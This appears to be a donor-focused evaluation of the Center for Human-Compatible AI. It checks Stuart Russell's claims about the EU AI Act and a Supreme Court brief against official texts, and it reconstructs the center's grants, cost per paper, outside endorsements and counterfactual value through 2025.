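The center also held a workshop on proof in Berkeley on October 7–9, 2022. It was the center's first government-funded workshop, paid for by the National Science Foundation (NSF). The 51 attendees included researchers in AI, control theory and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves as intended), as well as philosophers, lawyers, senior industry researchers and government representatives. A related online workshop covered the ethical design of AI.

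The aim was a research agenda for building AI systems whose behavior people can verify. The 2023 report doesn't include the agenda or say whether the participants completed one. The NSF's support is still useful evidence of respectability, one of Open Philanthropy's goals in 2016, because the NSF is a public science agency and not a donor already committed to AI safety.

### The claim about the EU's AI Act

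In the 2023 report, Russell makes two claims about law that readers can compare with official texts. The first is that he was "instrumental" in getting the European Union's AI Act to treat recommender systems as "high-risk". Under that label, their makers would have had to manage risks, keep detailed technical documents and provide for human oversight.

In May 2023 the Act was still a draft. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* (2023), the text that passed a vote in the European Parliament on May 11 had recently added the recommender systems of very large online platforms to the high-risk list. The full Parliament adopted its position on June 14, with 499 votes in favor, 28 against and 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary). The text then went to negotiations with the other EU institutions.

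Parliament's amendments, as published by the European Union, would have added only some recommender systems to the high-risk list, namely those that very large social media platforms use to recommend users' posts. The European Commission's original proposal did not include these systems. Under another amendment, a listed system would have counted as high-risk only if it also met criteria concerning significant risk of harm.

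Parliament's item adding recommender systems to the high-risk list was dropped during the negotiations and is not in the text that the Council of the European Union published for final adoption in 2024. The item next to it in Parliament's amendments, on AI meant to influence elections, did become law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act to simplify its rules, but the 2024 text shows that the change Russell claimed was not in the law as first adopted.

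Russell's role is harder to judge. His only evidence is a mention of "multiple calls" with members of Parliament and Commission negotiators. He may well have helped persuade Parliament, but the official texts don't show who proposed the idea or why members accepted it. A statement from one of those members would be better evidence. CHAI's staff evidently edited the web page after May 31, but it still presents the change as secure.

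### The claim about the Supreme Court

The second claim concerns a brief that Jonathan Stray, CHAI's specialist in recommender systems, wrote with others for the US Supreme Court. The case, Gonzalez v. Google, was about Section 230, the law that largely protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that the protection shouldn't cover YouTube's recommendations of videos by the Islamic State group. Stray and his co-authors argued that the law shouldn't distinguish between types of algorithm, because they thought this would discourage people from inventing better ones. They wanted liability to depend on whether a platform had contributed to harm.

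Russell says participants cited the brief in oral argument "before the Court ultimately agreed" that making platforms liable for users' speech was the wrong way to regulate powerful AI in media. Later on the same page, he calls the case "upcoming".

On May 18, 2023, the Court issued a short unsigned opinion declining to decide how Section 230 applied, because the family seemed to have little or no valid claim. It relied on Twitter v. Taamneh, which it decided the same day. In that case, relatives of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an antiterrorism law. The justices unanimously found that the relatives hadn't alleged facts showing that the companies knowingly gave substantial help to the attack. They treated the recommendation software as a general tool that matched all kinds of content with users likely to be interested.

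The outcome was compatible with the brief, since both platforms won and the Court asked how far the companies had contributed to the harm. But the Court took that question from the antiterrorism law, and the justices gave no opinion on the best way to regulate AI. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that the decisions were narrow and that cases with different facts might end differently. CHAI can fairly take credit for helping to put an argument before the Court, but the Court did not adopt that argument.

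## The funding record and what it says about donors' return

The progress reports give no figures for income or spending, so a donor has to reconstruct them from the funders' notices. The notices record about $24 million for the center since August 2016, about 86% of it from Open Philanthropy.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy followed its founding grant of $5,555,550 with two more to UC Berkeley. A grant dated November 2019 in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* provided $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. The third grant, dated January 2021 in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, was by far the largest, at $11,955,246 over five years. The three grants total $17,710,796.

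Open Philanthropy changed the amount of the 2021 grant in April 2024 and didn't publish the old figure beside the new one. The change probably added about $600,000, the difference between the present total of Open Philanthropy's support for CHAI and the total of over $17.1 million given on the EA Forum in June 2022.

Open Philanthropy also made at least five grants to BERI for its work with the center. Part of the earliest grant paid for BERI's core staff, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for machine learning engineers because conversations with professors and students had convinced it that the center needed them. It added $705,000 that November. In 2022 it paid for a computer cluster for CHAI's own use and a part-time administrator to run it. A later grant supported interns.

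The other large source is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose grants for CHAI came mostly from Jaan Tallinn. SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $779,000 for CHAI in late 2020, but CHAI announced $799,000. The EA Forum's figure of "nearly $780,000" matches the lower amount. SFF listed another $247,000 as general support for BERI, while CHAI described it as money for BERI's work with CHAI.

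In early 2021 Tallinn's support went to one researcher, Andrew Critch, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Later that year Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, each gave about $250,000 to BERI for CHAI (the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2021). The fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists a smaller amount. FLI joined Tallinn as a funder in the 2023-H1 round, which brought $631,000 for BERI's work with CHAI (the fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2023).

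| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launch of the center, over five years |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $403,890 | Contractors and staff |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley | $200,000 | Student and postdoc research |
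| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $705,000 | Machine learning researchers and other support |
| Late 2020 | SFF | UC Berkeley Foundation | $779,000 | General support of CHAI |
| Late 2020 | SFF | BERI | $247,000 | Work with CHAI, according to CHAI |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Research and student training, over five years |
| Early 2021 | SFF | UC Berkeley Foundation | $898,000 | Andrew Critch's work at CHAI |
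| Late 2021 | SFF | BERI | $498,000 | Work with CHAI |
| February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $1,126,160 | Computer cluster |
| After February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $500,000 | Interns, over two years |
| Late 2022 | SFF | BERI | $168,000 | Work with CHAI |
| Early 2023 | SFF | BERI | $631,000 | Work with CHAI |
| By June 2022 | Effective Altruism Funds | CHAI | Over $120,000 | Not stated |

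The total is about $24.0 million, of which $4.5 million went through BERI. Each gift appears once, under the donor who made it. Adding BERI's later spending on CHAI would count the same money twice. So would adding Good Ventures' notices to Open Philanthropy's, since both describe the same grants.

The table leaves out the $340,000 from FLI and the $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust that Russell already had for research in 2016. Including them would raise the total to about $25.9 million.

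The total is approximate for other reasons too. SFF's figures are recommendations, and the fund warns that some grants may never be completed. The internship figure is the original award, which Open Philanthropy may have increased. Gifts from individuals may be missing.

### The budget Russell expected

In 2016 Russell told Open Philanthropy that a fully funded center could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The founding grant averaged $1.1 million a year, less than the low end of his first-year estimate.

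The dated grants from late 2020 onwards total $16.8 million. If the center spent that over five years, it spent about $3.4 million a year, a little under half of the $7 million Russell had hoped for in 2016. Unless unpublished gifts made up the difference, donors paid for a much smaller center than he had in mind. CHAI probably never had a $7 million budget, so it would be unfair to judge its results against one.

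With the founding grant, Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast of a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider the center's reputation reasonably good. Both conditions had to hold, so Open Philanthropy must have thought each at least 50% likely.

Its notice doesn't record the outcome. The known grants suggest that the spending condition was hard to meet by August 2018. An average year of the founding grant, all of the 2017 grant to BERI and a year of Leverhulme money total $1.67 million. The center could still have passed $2 million by spending the founding grant faster than average or by using gifts missing from the record. The forecast may also have included Russell's other research grants in the center's spending.

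The condition about reputation probably held. Open Philanthropy gave more money in 2019 and more than doubled its yearly support in 2021, which it would be unlikely to do if its advisers thought poorly of the center. But even if both parts of the forecast came true, that would be weak evidence that the center made any AI system safer, because a center can spend $2 million a year and be well regarded without doing so.

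### What a paper cost

The 2021 grant averages about $2.39 million a year, or about $75,000 for each of the 32 student papers that Russell counted for May 2022 to April 2023. The result varies a good deal depending on what a donor counts.

| Yearly funding | Papers a year | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 grant, $2.39 million | 36, the yearly rate for all researchers in 2020–21 | $66,000 |
| 2021 grant, $2.39 million | 32, Russell's count of student papers in 2022–23 | $75,000 |
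| 2021 grant, $2.39 million | 26, the different titles in the 2023 report's lists for Russell, students and fellows | $92,000 |
| All dated grants since late 2020, $3.36 million | 32 | $105,000 |
| 2021 grant, $2.39 million | 16, if students would have written half of the 32 anyway | $149,000 |

None of these is the true cost. A grant's yearly average isn't what the center spent in a given year, since universities can carry money forward. Many of the papers, including the Go paper, also had authors paid by other institutions.

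Comparing the cost per item over time would be even more misleading, because the 2020 report's appendix covers far more kinds of work than the 2023 count of student papers. Four average years of the founding grant come to $4.4 million, and the appendix has 183 entries, so the same calculation gives about $24,000 an entry. The roughly threefold increase by 2023 doesn't show that CHAI had become less efficient.

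Dividing the whole grant by the number of papers also leaves out whatever else the money bought. Open Philanthropy gave the 2021 grant for student training as well as research. Founders Pledge reported that CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 PhD students in 2020–21, and for 25 students the grant comes to about $96,000 each a year. That figure is no better as a measure of value, but it is closer to what Open Philanthropy said it was paying for. Neither figure measures the papers' quality, which matters because a single result that changed how companies train AI would be worth more than all the other papers on the list.

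### The outside assessments

Founders Pledge recommended CHAI to donors concerned about AI safety as one of the best places to give. It praised the research, the training of new researchers and Russell's work with governments and the public. It also thought a center at a leading university could make a controversial subject academically respectable.

Founders Pledge took much of this assessment from Open Philanthropy. The first reason it gives is that Open Philanthropy, its "research partner", recommended the center. On technical research it deferred to Daniel Dewey, who investigated four of the grants in the table for Open Philanthropy and saw "some evidence" that CHAI was helping the field grow. The statement that no comparably senior researcher is more focused on extreme risks from AI comes from Open Philanthropy's 2016 notice. Founders Pledge disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made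 unrelated grants to it.

The recommendation may still be right, since Open Philanthropy's staff probably knew the center better than any other outsider. But both organizations' support for CHAI reflects a single judgment, so donors shouldn't count it as two independent endorsements.

Founders Pledge also overstated the mathematics when it credited CHAI with a proof that the assistance game leads to systems that are "necessarily deferential to humans". The proof holds only under certain conditions.

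Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, used to recommend CHAI too. Its *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI)* cites the Founders Pledge evaluation, the center's research output and its funding from Open Philanthropy as reasons, so the recommendation was not independent support for the center. Giving What We Can later removed CHAI from its list because it had decided to rely only on evaluators it had investigated itself, and at first it explained that it had not yet looked into Founders Pledge. The removal was therefore not a criticism of the center.

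SFF's process is the most separate of the assessments, and it estimates how much good the next dollar would do, which matters to donors. In each round a group of recommenders, usually six, estimate the value of giving each applicant more money, allowing for the possibility that the first $100,000 matters more than the tenth. The funders decide how much to trust each recommender, and software combines the estimates into proposed grants. The recommenders then discuss the results and revise their numbers.

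CHAI received $779,000 through this process in late 2020, the largest amount in the round. This is evidence that informed people thought the center could use more money well. However, SFF doesn't publish the recommenders' reasons. It also designed the process to favor applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, so a large grant may reflect one person's enthusiasm.

### What would have happened anyway

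A donor's counterfactual return is what the money brought about that would not have happened without it. The case for such a return is strongest for the founding grant, since Russell would not have announced the center without substantial new money. The main alternative was a National Science Foundation grant worth roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, or $0.7 million to $1 million a year, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy gave. If Russell had won it, the founding grant would have let the center start earlier and grow larger. Otherwise, the center may not have existed without the founding grant.

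But two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's money for UC Berkeley came in 2021, and it published much less reasoning for that grant than for the 2016 one. The 2016 notice has a budget, a forecast and a discussion of other funders, while the 2021 notice has only one sentence of reasoning, which is that a longer commitment and more money would let CHAI expand its research and student training. There is little sign in Russell's later figures that student numbers grew.

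By 2021 the center also had another large donor. SFF recommended almost $1.7 million for CHAI through the UC Berkeley Foundation in late 2020 and early 2021. If Tallinn would have given more had Open Philanthropy given less, then part of the 2021 grant replaced Tallinn's money, and that part in effect paid for whatever Tallinn funded instead. The same applies to a small donor today. If someone gives CHAI $100,000 and a large funder responds by cutting its next grant by $60,000, the center gains only $40,000, and the other $60,000 goes wherever the large funder prefers.

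The argument for field-building is that AI safety was such a small field that one more researcher made a noticeable difference, particularly one who would go on to train others. Founders Pledge pointed out that few academic centers worked on AI safety and that efforts to make AI more capable were far larger. Dylan Hadfield-Menell now runs a group at MIT, and Open Philanthropy has given BERI $30,000 to support it. If CHAI's donors are partly responsible for Hadfield-Menell's choice of subject, they are also partly responsible for some of that group's work.

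The objection is that most of these people would have had research careers anyway. The professors had posts before the center opened, Berkeley's best PhD students rarely lack funding, and Russell was already lecturing on the dangers of AI. This is a good reason not to credit CHAI for the number of papers its members wrote or the jobs its graduates found, but a weaker reason to dismiss its influence on their research topics, which Open Philanthropy hoped to change.

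For the annual workshop, this correction could more than triple the estimated cost of each change in someone's work. Founders Pledge put the workshop's cost at about $1,000 per attendee. If just over half of attendees changed their work because of it, as participants in the 2020 online workshop reported, each change would cost about $2,000. If 35% of attendees would have changed their work anyway, each additional change would cost about $6,700.

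Even the higher figure is low compared with the cost of employing a researcher for a year. So the workshop could be good value even with its effect heavily discounted, provided the changes lasted and led to useful work. CHAI has published no follow-up showing whether they did.

The effect of BERI's purchases is easier to check than that of general support. A donor could ask which experiments used the computer cluster, how long they would have taken without it and whether the university could have provided the same machines. It is much harder to say what a center with many salaried professors would have lacked without a general grant.

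### Funding since 2023

SFF seems to have stopped supporting CHAI after early 2023. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists no grants for CHAI, or for BERI's work with it, in the second half of that year. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists none either, and its only grant to UC Berkeley, of $365,000, is for Professor Emma Pierson's work. For 2025, Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund Recommendations* shows a grant for BERI's work with CLTC, another Berkeley center, but none for its work with CHAI. The lists include only successful applicants, so CHAI may have been turned down or not applied.

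Open Philanthropy was still supporting people at the center in 2025, though not always through CHAI. That February it gave $775,000 to Anca Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, and another $59,400 to BERI for the same laboratory. If CHAI counts the laboratory's papers in a future report, donors to the center will need to remember that these grants paid for some of them.

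The 2021 grant's five-year term ended around January 2026, although the university may have had longer to spend the remaining money. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has renewed the grant. A July 2025 list of its grants to Berkeley includes the 2021 award (Open Philanthropy), which then still had about six months to run.

A donor thinking of giving now needs to know whether the 2021 grant has been renewed or replaced. It provided about 70% of the yearly funding that can be traced since late 2020. If nothing has replaced it, the center may have had to cut student places or staff, and a new gift could prevent further cuts. If Coefficient Giving has renewed it at the same level, a small gift will probably make much less difference.
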